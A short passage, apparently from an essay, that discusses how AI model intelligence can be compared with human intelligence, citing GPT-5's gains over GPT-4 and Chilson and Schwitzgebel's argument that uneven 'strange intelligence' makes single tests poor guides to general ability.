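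No single number can settle how a model compares with people, but some comparisons do not need one. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues scored, so it comes out ahead however one weights them. GPT-5 and a typical accountant cannot be ranked this way, because GPT-5 knows more mathematics but the accountant can remember what a client told her last week. One can therefore say that models have become more intelligent without being able to say whether they have overtaken people, or exactly when.

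Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument implies that testers can't conclude that a model lacks general intelligence because it fails at something easy, since strange intelligence will often fail where people would not. They also can't assume that a model that succeeds on one kind of test will succeed on another. An employer who learns that a job applicant won an olympiad medal can safely assume that she can also read a timetable and will remember her instructions tomorrow, but would have to check whether a model could do these things.
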